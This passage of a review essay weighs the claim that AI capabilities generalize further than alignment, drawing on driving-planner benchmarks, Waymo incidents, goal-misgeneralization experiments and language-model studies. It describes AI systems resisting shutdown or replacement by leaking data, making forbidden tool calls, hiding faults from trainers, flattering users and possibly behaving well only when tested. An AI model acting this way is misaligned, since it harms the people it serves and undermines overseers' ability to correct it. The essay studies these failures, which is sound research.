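| Orion | 53.0 → 51.2 | 52.0% → 46.0% | 3.4% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 74.1 → 67.1 | 70.7% → 56.7% | 9.4% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 82.6 → 71.7 | 79.3% → 55.0% | 13.2% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 83.3 → 75.4 | 78.5% → 61.1% | 9.5% | 22.2% |
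| PlanT 2.0 | 87.8 → 73.3 | 85.0% → 58.0% | 16.5% | 31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | 95.6 → 94.0 | 97.0% → 95.3% | 1.7% | 1.8% |

On average, the learned planners lost 22.8 percent of their success rate but only 8.6 percent of their driving score. A collision turns a success into a failure but removes only part of the driving score. TCP's driving score hardly changed, although it lost a fifth of its successes. The researchers had extended the expert to handle these scenes, so its results show that the altered routes were solvable, but not that rules generalize better than learning.

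Gerstenecker and colleagues left out route completion because cars can nearly always finish such short routes. They report that when the four strongest planners failed, it was mostly because they kept driving. When trucks or hay bales blocked the whole road, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to continue at full speed. When a wall blocked the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it, all four planners went from near-perfect results to zero. SimLingo hit people walking along its lane in 87 percent of trials.

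These scenes require the car to stop or follow slowly, so a planner that always stalled would do well in many of them. The benchmark also tests whether planners can get past harmless objects, such as a construction site in the next lane. Two of the four planners drove about 10 percent slower in these scenes, and PlanT 2.0 swerved around objects that weren't in its way, but none of the four had much trouble getting past. Across both kinds of scene, the planners tended to err by driving on rather than by stopping.

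Stopping and waiting was rare in the planners' training data, so it was an unfamiliar maneuver rather than a simple fallback. This counts against the argument that safety is easier because it may require only a stop. Caution that the planners had already learned transferred better. When an object they already slowed or stopped for was altered, such as a pedestrian replaced by an animal, a combined measure of driving score and success fell by only 7 percent on average, compared with 54 percent in scenes that called for unfamiliar behavior.

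Some apparent safety failures were also harmless. SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6 to 33 percent of trials when the signs had snow or stickers on them. SimLingo still stopped, but too far from the line for the simulator to count the stop.

### Taking out one term

Whether a planner stalls or collides also depends on what its designers tell it to optimize. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the path a learned planner proposes, using a term that rewards progress and a test that rejects paths leading to a collision. In trials on 36 routes, removing the progress term cut collisions from 10 to 2, but the car tended to stall and covered an average of only 58 percent of each route. Removing the collision test instead raised collisions from 10 to 17, while the car drove almost exactly as far as before.

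On the full set of 220 routes, the method reduced the VAD planner's collisions by 17 percent, from 117 to 97. Collisions per kilometer fell more, by 31 percent, because the car also drove about a fifth farther. A study that reports only one of these figures can make the planner look considerably more or less safe.

Training on staged dangerous scenes also matters. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that two planners collided in 28.0 and 37.5 percent of closed-loop tests built around imminent crashes. Further training on scenes designed to exploit each planner's weaknesses cut these rates to 12.2 and 19.2 percent and largely preserved normal driving. Training on another set of dangerous scenes gave both planners their smallest open-loop path errors, but one of them still collided in 38.8 percent of closed-loop tests. Much of the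 harm in rare scenes thus seems to come from a lack of training on them, but a planner can have low open-loop error without having learned to avoid crashes.

### What 220 million miles can prove

Waymo's fleet crashes less often than human drivers. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same four cities. It found 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind reported to police and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The first figure is based on 64 Waymo crashes. If that count is the only source of random variation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is about 59 to 75 percent.

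The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the paper's main results as 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96 percent fewer intersection crashes. Waymo's own figures now cover more than 220 million miles. EVwire reports 94 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, or 45 fewer than human drivers would have had, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 48. With so few crashes, the 95 percent interval for the reduction is about 82 to 99 percent, again treating the human rate as exact.

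Deaths are much harder to assess. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, so average human driving would cause about two or three deaths in 220 million miles. By the 3/n rule, driving that far without a death would rule out only rates above about 1.4 per 100 million. Showing that the rate was below half the human average would take about 480 million miles without a death, and the human death rate on city streets may differ from that average.

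These comparisons cover all the miles, most of them routine, that automated and human drivers travel, so they don't show whether skill or safety holds up better under distribution shift. There is also the least data where conditions are newest. IIHS found 4 percent more crashes for Waymo than for human drivers in Austin, but the sample was small, and Waymo leaves Atlanta out of its published city comparisons because it has driven too few miles there.

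### The bus that the cars didn't want to block

In Texas, drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus displaying its stop signals. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses, then set off again too early. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. Waymo had designed its software to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, it released an update that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The software then sometimes treated a Waymo car that was correctly waiting as an obstruction and moved it on.

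The Waymo case is closer to a design error than to a learned constraint failing in a new environment. The cars still drove competently when they broke a safety rule, but the buses and the law hadn't changed. Waymo had changed the software, which then prioritized one design goal over another.

Waymo's record with stopped school buses also shows how easily a rare failure can be missed in an average. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions between late September and mid-November, when NHTSA estimated that it drove about two million miles a week. That is less than one known citation per million miles. The relevant measure is violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, but none of these records gives the number of encounters.

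Waymo finished updating the affected cars on November 17, 2025, but violations continued. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car then drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

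Most of the incidents had happened after the update, so in November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether it had fixed the problem (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

### Dark signals all at once

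On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the reply before proceeding. At about 5 p.m., requests began to arrive faster than workers could answer them.

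Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a car's request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 50 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the newest request will wait five minutes for a worker. Waymo's real figures aren't public, and the company declined at a city hearing to give its ratio of remote workers to cars, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

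Waymo (2026) disclosed in a filing to California's regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96 percent of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

The cars failed at their task here but kept to their cautious rule. A single dark signal was a familiar situation for them, but it was new for hundreds of cars to meet dark signals at the same time and rely on the same remote workers. Tests of one car at a time will miss this kind of shift.

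A halted car can also be a hazard. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes a disabled Waymo car that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another that blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. A stalled car held up one public transit vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. A cost function that counts only collisions would assign zero to all of these stops. Whether the cars were "incompetent but safe" depends on whether harm to people outside the scene counts.

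### Why fleets are weak evidence

These two cases show that a deployed fleet can fail either way, but they provide little evidence about whether learned constraints generalize worse than learned skills.

- Designers write some of the rules. Caution at dark signals and the aim of not blocking buses were deliberate choices, so a failure may reveal a bad rule rather than a lesson that didn't transfer.
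- People help. A remote worker can rescue a stuck car, cause a violation or, when too busy, turn a short pause into a long stop.
- Operators restrict where and when cars drive. In April 2026, a Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit and slowed down but didn't stop. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded by keeping cars away from places and weather with a high risk of flooding. Its crash record therefore leaves out some of the situations most likely to cause trouble.
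- The software keeps changing. Millions of miles combine many versions, and an update can remove one failure or introduce another.

The public record also covers crashes more fully than stoppages. US companies must report crashes, but Waymo treats its regular data on stoppages as confidential and released the power-cut figures as an exception. Recalls deal with safety defects, so they are biased towards cars that keep going. After the flood recall, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) announced another for cars that could enter closed work zones and continue at speed. A count of recalls would make unsafe driving look more common than stalling, whatever the true rates.

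### Stalls and collisions in the same scenes

Better evidence would be stall and collision rates for the same scenes, grouped by how often similar scenes appear in the training data. A tester could use one fixed version of the software, switch off remote help and sort the scenes into groups with, say, 0, 1 to 9, 10 to 999, and 1,000 or more similar training examples. Half the scenes in each group should require the car to stop and half should require it to continue, so that a planner that always stops or always continues doesn't score well. For each group, the tester would report the number of scenes, stalls, collisions and broken rules, along with any case where stopping caused harm.

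If collisions and rule violations increased by a much larger factor than stalls as scenes got rarer, that would support the claim that safety fails before task competence, at least for that planner. The opposite pattern would support the claim that task competence fails first. Operators could run a similar test by replaying their logs in simulation without the remote worker's answers. They could also publish how many times their cars encountered stopped school buses or dark traffic signals, so that others could calculate failure rates.

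*Fail2Drive* already has the paired design, but it would need many more scenes. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between collision rates of 1 and 2 percent requires about 2,300 scenes in each group.

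## The claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment

Researchers in AI alignment worry that a general-purpose AI system could keep its skills in unfamiliar conditions but stop acting as people intended. Nate Soares (2022), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summed up this worry by claiming that capabilities generalize further than alignment, and people still argue about the claim.

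Soares expects that some AI system will eventually master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without evolving to build rockets. He calls this change a "sharp left turn" and predicts that the system's good behavior won't survive it. In his illustration, a fictional company, OpenMind, trains AI systems in video games and simulations. It teaches them to let operators remove them from a game, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft and to answer moral questions correctly, and all of this seems to work. After the sharp left turn, a system still applies what it learned about clear thinking, such as not convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely. But the lesson about accepting removal fails, because a system that plans well enough will notice that it can't achieve its goals if it is shut down.

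People who repeat the phrase can mean at least three things:

- The coverage reading: in a finished system, skills such as forming accurate beliefs work in a wider range of situations than honesty or kindness does.
- The training reading: training tends to produce skills that work almost everywhere, but goals that match the intended ones only in situations like those in training.
- The leap reading: at some point ability rises sharply, and alignment that had held until then fails.

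A person who values honesty can be honest in almost any situation, so the coverage reading may be false of an AI system that has really learned to value honesty. The training reading would still be true if training rarely produced such a system. The leap reading also predicts that ability will grow suddenly. If it grows gradually, developers can find failures in weaker systems and improve their methods before stronger ones arrive.

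### A wrong logarithm and a wrong value

Most arguments for the claim support the training reading. Suppose an AI model has learned to calculate logarithms but, because of a quirk in its training data, nearly always makes the first digit a 2. For the base-10 logarithm of 5,000, it gives 2.70 instead of 3.70. If it uses that figure to calculate the load on a simulated bridge, the result will be wrong by a factor of ten and the bridge may collapse. The model can then trace the error back to the logarithm and stop defaulting to a 2.

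Suppose the same model has also learned to make people depend on it, because raters gave high marks to answers that encouraged dependence. It may notice this about itself, but the habit won't make its work fail, as an engineering error can make a bridge collapse. If it decides to change, its existing goals will determine how, and it could drop its kindness as easily as its manipulation. Defenders of the claim conclude that slightly flawed skills, unlike slightly flawed values, tend to correct themselves in new surroundings.

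This is probably the best argument for the claim, but it applies only to systems that can notice mistakes and adjust while in use, which a fixed policy on a slippery floor can't do. Some mistakes also take years to show, or do their damage before anyone can learn from them. And people object to bad behavior, which provides some feedback about values.

Training has a similar imbalance, because general ability helps with almost any task, including one that the developers set up badly. If they meant to train a model on weather records but loaded Spanish Wikipedia, the model would still learn something useful. Mistakes in feedback about behavior are more harmful. If raters prefer the honest answer in 95 of 100 comparisons and a flattering falsehood in the other five, a model that is always honest wins 95, while one that predicts what each rater wants to hear wins all 100. Training therefore favors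 the second model, which also needs a better understanding of people.

Soares compares good reasoning to a well that many kinds of training slide into, because accurate thinking follows the same simple rules everywhere. But the well has "a free parameter", the system's goal, and he sees no similar pull towards human goals. He also thinks that ability works directly against alignment, because a plan that succeeds in a difficult setting has to get around obstacles, including people trying to change the plan's goal.

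### Two explanations of Alice's flights

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use a small example to explain how several goals can fit the same training record. An assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. It gives each flight the score

θ₁ × price + θ₂ × stops + θ₃ × night,

where "night" is 1 for a trip with a night flight and 0 otherwise. It then looks for weights that give the highest scores to the flights Alice chose. Her real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes high prices, stops and night flights. The assistant happens to settle on 1, −5 and 2. The table shows the two choices it learned from, followed by a hypothetical new one.

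| Choice | Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, first | Price 7, non-stop, night (Alice's choice) | −10 | 9 |
| | Price 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| | Price 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Training, second | Price 8, non-stop, night (Alice's choice) | −11 | 10 |
| | Price 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| | Price 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |
| New | Price 4, non-stop, day | −4 | 4 |
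| | Price 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

The assistant agrees with Alice on both training choices, then books the flight she would like less, although its arithmetic is correct throughout. In training, the only non-stop option always included a night flight, so Alice seemed willing to pay for night flights when she merely tolerated them. One example of her choosing a cheap daytime flight over an expensive night flight, both non-stop, would have ruled out the assistant's weights, but someone would have had to think of including it.

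### What evolution is evidence of

Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favored whatever spread an individual's genes, but it gave people a taste for food and sex rather than a desire to spread their genes. When humans became clever enough to reason about reproduction, they kept these tastes and invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing. Skeptics answer that people still pursue most of what evolution could select for directly, including food, status and children.

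Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human ability leapt because people began to pass on learning that had nearly all been lost at death, and that AI development has no such cause for a leap. He supposes that a brain makes two learning updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. If people passed on even one ten-thousandth of those updates, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. AI developers don't waste learning on this scale, because they put most of their computing power into one large model instead of millions of short-lived ones.

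Pope also rejects the parallel about goals. People today have new brains that learned their desires in the modern world, so they aren't ancestral humans who have moved to a new environment. In machine-learning terms, the comparison is between two training runs, so it doesn't show how one trained system behaves after a distribution shift.

Pope accepts that progress could be rapid, since AI systems might speed up AI research or collect their own training data. He considers self-collected data riskier because it could gradually change a system's values. But he expects current alignment methods to keep working after most advances. He lists eight such methods and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicts that none of the 88 pairings would conflict catastrophically. He also suggests testing pairings at random. Critics object that the advances on his list are small, and that larger ones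 would change more things at once.

Others dispute his account of evolution. One commenter on Pope's essay points out that many animals also pass on learning, as when birds teach their young to find food, so culture can't be the whole explanation. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that understanding the cause of one event doesn't make all of evolution irrelevant to AI, and that the same standard would rule out most arguments from precedent. Pope replies in a comment with an analogy from his essay, that if one carmaker's cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, other carmakers have nothing to learn from the explosions, however similar their cars look.

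Pope's argument weakens the leap reading more than the training reading. If he is right about culture, human history gives little reason to expect a sudden jump in AI ability. But the arguments about logarithms and Alice's flights don't depend on evolution.

### Judging is easier than doing

Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), mainly because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof usually takes less work than finding one, and young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it. AI training seems to fit this pattern, since a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an output, is often a small network or a single layer on top of a much larger model.

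Millidge also expects AI models to learn human values with almost no extra effort. People discuss their values constantly, so a model that learns to predict their writing has to learn a lot about what they care about. Millidge argues that uncertainty is also easier to handle when judging outcomes than when trying to achieve them. A judge that is unsure about an outcome can assume the worst, but an agent that is unsure how to reach a goal has no such simple rule. Millidge added in 2024 that AI agents struggled with long real-world tasks, but they have improved a great deal since.

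Other opponents of Soares's claim also point out that training the language model GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, while adapting it to summarize text as people wanted cost only thousands. They argue that if a model already has an accurate picture of what people want, alignment only has to make the model act on it.

Defenders of the claim reply that a system can know what people value without valuing it, as a con artist does. Predicting moral judgments is a capability, so both sides expect AI models to get better at it. Soares wrote in 2022 that he wouldn't count correct answers to moral questions as evidence against his view. He admitted this was inconvenient, since skeptics might see no convincing evidence until it was too late. He said he might change his mind if AI systems passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he didn't specify the thresholds.

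OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests whether values learned from text shape a model's behavior in new settings. It found that training on documents chosen to shape behavior had less effect as the settings became less like the training data.

Millidge concedes part of the defenders' point, acknowledging that it isn't clear how to instill values in an agent that acts partly without planning, and that an agent may find and exploit a reward model's errors. Suppose a judge rates plans accurately, except that one in a thousand is a terrible plan that it rates above every good one. An agent that considers 10 random plans and picks the highest-rated will choose a terrible one about 1 percent of the time. An agent that considers 10,000 will almost always do so. The same judge can therefore become less safe as the agent becomes more capable, unless something keeps the agent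 close to familiar plans. Assuming the worst when the judge is uncertain helps only if it is uncertain about the plans it misrates, and here it is confident about them.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard evidence for the training reading comes from experiments on goal misgeneralization, the capable pursuit of an unintended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in CoinRun, the platform game that Kenton and colleagues also used. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. Their only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always beside a wall at the right end of the level.

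The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. To find out whether it was heading for the wall, they made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, so "move right" describes its behavior better than "go to the wall" or "get the coin".

Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level could cope with coins placed anywhere.

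The two papers define the failure differently. Langosco and colleagues compare how well an agent's path is explained by pursuit of some goal and by a simple rule linking what the agent saw to its next move. If reward is low but the goal makes the path more likely than the rule does, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. They checked this definition on artificial paths in a grid. The goal explanation received a probability of 0.9999 when a path led directly to the wrong square, and about 0.07 when a path mostly wandered at random.

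Shah and colleagues add that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a better prompt or a little extra training would get it to do the task. Otherwise, they count the failure as a loss of ability. Their definition requires the system to behave as if it were pursuing a goal, but not to contain a goal or desire.

They also describe a failure that nobody designed. An agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that took a wrong order, the agent followed the new partner and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent could observe the penalties it was receiving, but they did not change its behavior.

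These experiments show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but not how often. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce it. They propose measuring what fraction of the features that never vary in training cause the failure when someone changes them. With 5,000 such features, a system would have about 50 weaknesses if the fraction were 1 percent, and probably none if it were one in a million.

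### What could correct values after training

Both sides can accept that developers won't anticipate every situation, but opponents of the claim expect people to keep correcting AI systems by monitoring them, retraining them and using other AI models to look for faults. Overseers also have advantages, such as being able to inspect a system's internal workings and test it in simulations. People may contradict themselves about minor matters, but they reliably object to being killed, and catastrophic errors matter most.

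Defenders answer that retraining fixes only the problems people notice, and people often miss them even in hindsight. A system that understands its trainers well may also learn to hide its faults instead of correcting them.

A system that wanted to have the values its developers intended could correct a mistaken value as it would a mistaken logarithm, by checking it against an outside source. Defenders of the claim reply that developers would first have to instill this desire accurately enough and make it strong enough to override the system's other desires. The dispute is then about how accurate the initial training has to be, which neither side has worked out. If roughly right is good enough, the system's values will tend to move closer to the intended ones. Otherwise, small errors will persist and do more damage as the system becomes more capable.

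### Whether alignment is a separate thing

The idea of a free parameter fits some systems very well. If a programmer reverses the sign of a chess program's scores, the same search will find losing moves as skillfully as it found winning ones. Alice's flight assistant has the same structure. It stores her supposed preferences in three weights, and its search works with any weights.

A neural network trained on human writing may not have a goal that can vary independently of its abilities. Some opponents of the claim think practical intelligence is more like a large collection of habits than a planner with a goal attached. A model might learn both how and when to help people from the same examples. In that case, ability and alignment could succeed or fail together.

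CoinRun gives some support to both views. In its behavior, the agent clearly kept its skill at jumping after the change but not its pursuit of the coin. But the network doesn't seem to have contained a single wrong goal, because its critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, while the part that chose actions kept the agent running through it. And because the coin was always at the end of the level in training, we could equally say that the agent never learned the intended goal, rather than that it learned the goal and failed to carry it over.

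The readings therefore need different evidence. To test the coverage reading, researchers can compare how much a system's competence and honesty decline in new settings, although they will have the same trouble finding a common scale as they do with return and cost. Testing the training reading also requires finding out which goal the system learned, which researchers can't infer from good behavior in familiar settings.

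## Tests of the claim on language models

Researchers can compare how well a language model's skills and safety behavior carry over to a new setting only if they measure both there. Suppose a model solves 90 percent of harmless tasks and refuses 90 percent of harmful requests in ordinary chat. If it still solves 85 percent but refuses only 60 percent once it can operate software, its safety behavior has carried over less well than its skills, at least on this scale. The drop in refusals alone wouldn't show that, because task performance might have fallen just as much. Several of the best-known experiments report only one of the two measurements.

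In 2023, Wei and colleagues used the term "mismatched generalization" for cases where a model's skills extend to situations its safety training doesn't cover.

### Refusing in words, acting with tools

A language model becomes an agent when it can call tools, such as functions that send a payment or open a patient's record. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that refuse a harmful request in chat also refuse to carry it out with tools. They wrote each request in three versions: plain chat, chat with tools, and chat with tools plus the kind of pressure people use to get around safety training. A program checked every tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or skipping an approval.

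The table shows the results without added pressure for 384 harmful requests per model. The last column follows from the paper's other figures.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |
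| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |

Llama was about half as likely to make an unsafe call if it had refused the request in chat, but for Qwen, refusing made little difference.

The paper's main measure, in the fourth column, covers only requests the model refused in chat. The model's behavior on those requests can only stay the same or get worse, so the measure can't show the net change. Mistral, for example, failed to refuse 56 percent of the harmful requests in chat but made unsafe tool calls on only 35 percent. These two figures aren't quite comparable, because a model with tools counts as safe even if it gives a harmful answer in words.

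The results don't measure ability directly. The closest substitute is how often each model used a tool on harmless requests, which was 83 percent of the time for Llama and 40 percent for Command R. This rate doesn't show whether the calls were any good, but it does explain why Command R made few unsafe calls. The model used a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe, so it was safe mostly because it rarely used tools.

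Adding safety reminders to a neutral system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, cut Gemma's rate in the fourth column from 25 to 3 percent and Qwen's from 63 to 39 percent. Gemma could evidently recognize most of these requests as harmful when it had tools, but it didn't always act on that without a reminder, which looks more like a failure to apply a skill than a loss of it.

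Newer and larger models have the same problem. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They counted runs in which a model attempted a forbidden tool call but refused the request in its final message. There were 219 such runs even when the models were given safety reminders. That is about 5 percent of the harmful-request runs with reminders, assuming that a third of all harmful-request runs had them. Five of the seven harmful scenarios in each field used tricks designed to defeat safety training, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a new setting from the effect of an attack. In most fields, any call to a data tool counted as forbidden, so a model that opened the records, saw what they were and then declined to share them would have failed.

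*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found a smaller effect in models that also handle images. With tools, models with public weights failed to refuse 47.7 percent of the time, up from 40.7 percent, and proprietary models 26.3 percent of the time, up from 22.1 percent.

These three studies weakly favor an asymmetry. Tools usually let a model do more, so its skill probably held up or improved while its refusals got worse, but the claim about skill is assumed rather than measured.

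### Reading about good conduct

The OpenAI experiment on training documents controls better for ability. Its effect faded as tests moved away from the training data. Because of the experiment's design, this only indirectly supports the claim that alignment generalizes poorly.

OpenAI started with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, and added a stage called midtraining between the initial training on general text and the later training in reasoning. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which fictional AI systems behave well, another on the same number in which they behave badly, and a third on neither. All three copies then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. They had no safety training, which might have hidden the effect of the documents.

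The three copies ranked as expected on the multiple-choice questions that the documents were based on, but the differences were smaller on questions based on a safety textbook. In seven chat tests, the "good" and "bad" copies scored about the same on five and each scored higher on one, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither set of documents. In tests of agents, which included hidden rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the copies' average scores didn't differ significantly.

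All three copies also scored similarly on graduate-level science questions and competitive programming, so differences in ability can't explain the differences in conduct. But these scores don't show how well ability generalizes. Testing that would require teaching a skill in the same way, perhaps with 230,000 documents about an invented programming language, and measuring it in quizzes, chat and agent work. If the effect of that training also faded across those settings, the weakness would lie in midtraining and not in alignment. The later reasoning training may also have erased much of what the documents taught, regardless of how much the tests differed from them.

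Midtraining can work much better when fine-tuning follows it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discuss a "model spec", a description of how a model should behave and why. They then fine-tuned the models on short conversations in which an assistant follows the spec. In the tests, the model acted as a company's email agent, received information that it might be replaced, and could leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. The two stages together cut the average rate of harmful conduct from 68 to 5 percent for one model and from 54 to 7 percent for another, far more than either stage did alone.

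A toy experiment by Li and colleagues shows why the combination might help. They fine-tuned two models on the same statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one model on documents that attributed these tastes to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first model preferred cheaper items in art and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Like Alice's flights, the cheese data fitted several goals, and the documents determined which one the model learned. This is some evidence against the training reading of Soares's claim, because it suggests that developers can influence which goal a model learns from ambiguous examples.

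Explaining the reasons for rules also seems to help. When the spec contained only rules, one model sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harm. The rate fell from 20 to 2 percent when the spec also explained the rules, and to 12 percent when it added more detailed rules instead.

But the spec in the email experiment dealt with self-preservation, as did the test, so the test was new in format but not in subject. Li and colleagues also report no measure of ability alongside these rates, and a model too confused to carry out a leak would have scored well too.

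### Rewarding good conduct

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues describe a second OpenAI experiment, which rewarded a model for its own conduct. They generated difficult conversations in twelve domains, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation tested one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness or willingness to accept correction. These conversations made up 5 percent of the model's reinforcement learning data, and a comparison model got ordinary data in their place.

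| | OpenAI's midtraining | Li and colleagues | Jagadeesh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Stories about AI systems | Documents about a spec, then example conversations | Conversations graded for fifteen traits |
| Stage | Before reasoning training | Before and during fine-tuning | During reinforcement learning |
| Most distant tests | Agents that could scheme or cheat | Email agent facing replacement | Cheating, deception and scheming, among others |
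| Effect there | None on average | Large | Mostly positive |
| Ability | Equal on two tests | Not reported | Equal or better on four tests |

The trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests from outside the training data and had statistically significant gains on 30. It did significantly worse on three. Its score rose by an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53 tests, compared with 20 points on new conversations of the kind it had trained on. A little under half of the gain therefore carried over, though an average across such different tests is only a rough measure.

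In a stricter version, all the added conversations were about health. That model improved on 17 of 19 tests, and its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Midtraining had made no consistent difference on the same kind of task.

The reward explains at least part of the success. When the researchers kept the multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative tests improved significantly. The midtrained models had only read about good conduct, and no later stage rewarded it. But the two OpenAI experiments also differ in timing and underlying model, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

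The model's ability improved along with its conduct. Its score rose from 71.5 to 76.2 percent on graduate-level science and from 23.4 to 30.5 percent on software engineering, while its gains in mathematics and following instructions could be chance. These results suggest that the training didn't reduce ability, but they make the improvement in conduct harder to interpret, because some of the 53 tests measure knowledge as well as conduct. A model that knows more medicine will give safer medical answers even if its values haven't changed. The gains in coding honesty are harder to explain by greater knowledge.

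Two other explanations account for only part of the result. One is that the trained model refused more often, in 24 percent of alignment tests compared with 13 percent for the comparison model, and in 2.7 percent of everyday chats compared with 1.5 percent. But the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when neither model refused. The other is that it might have learned to recognize tests and behave well in them. Its average gain was 3.6 points on the 16 tests built from real users' conversations, which implies about 11.5 on the other 37. The model may behave best when a situation looks like a test, or the comparison model may have had less room to improve on real conversations.

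The trained model's good conduct also held up fairly well under pressure. A prompt to give bad medical guidance lowered its average score on five health tests from 0.455 to about 0.336, while the comparison model's fell from 0.395 to 0.144. Fine-tuning on harmful medical advice lowered the trained model's score on a general misalignment test by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for another model. But that other model had not been through any reinforcement learning, so a long course of any reinforcement learning might have provided similar resistance.

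These results count against the view that models learn good conduct only for situations like those in training. They don't show that good conduct generalizes as far as skill does, because Jagadeesh and colleagues didn't train a skill on health conversations alone and then test it on coding.

### Learning arithmetic and flattery together

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison, because their model learned a skill and a bad habit from the same training data. They fine-tuned Gemma-2b, a small model, to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed an answer and asked the model to confirm it. The proposed answers were always right, so "confirm correct answers" and "confirm every answer" fitted the data equally well.

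The model got better at finding greatest common divisors and at calculating remainders, which did not appear in the data. It also became more likely to agree with users who were wrong about greatest common divisors, other mathematics, capital cities and medicine. To separate flattery from ignorance, the researchers counted only questions that the model answered correctly when asked directly. This works well but not perfectly, because questions about remainders enter the count once the model learns to calculate them. It may agree with wrong users more readily on those questions since it is less sure of the answers.

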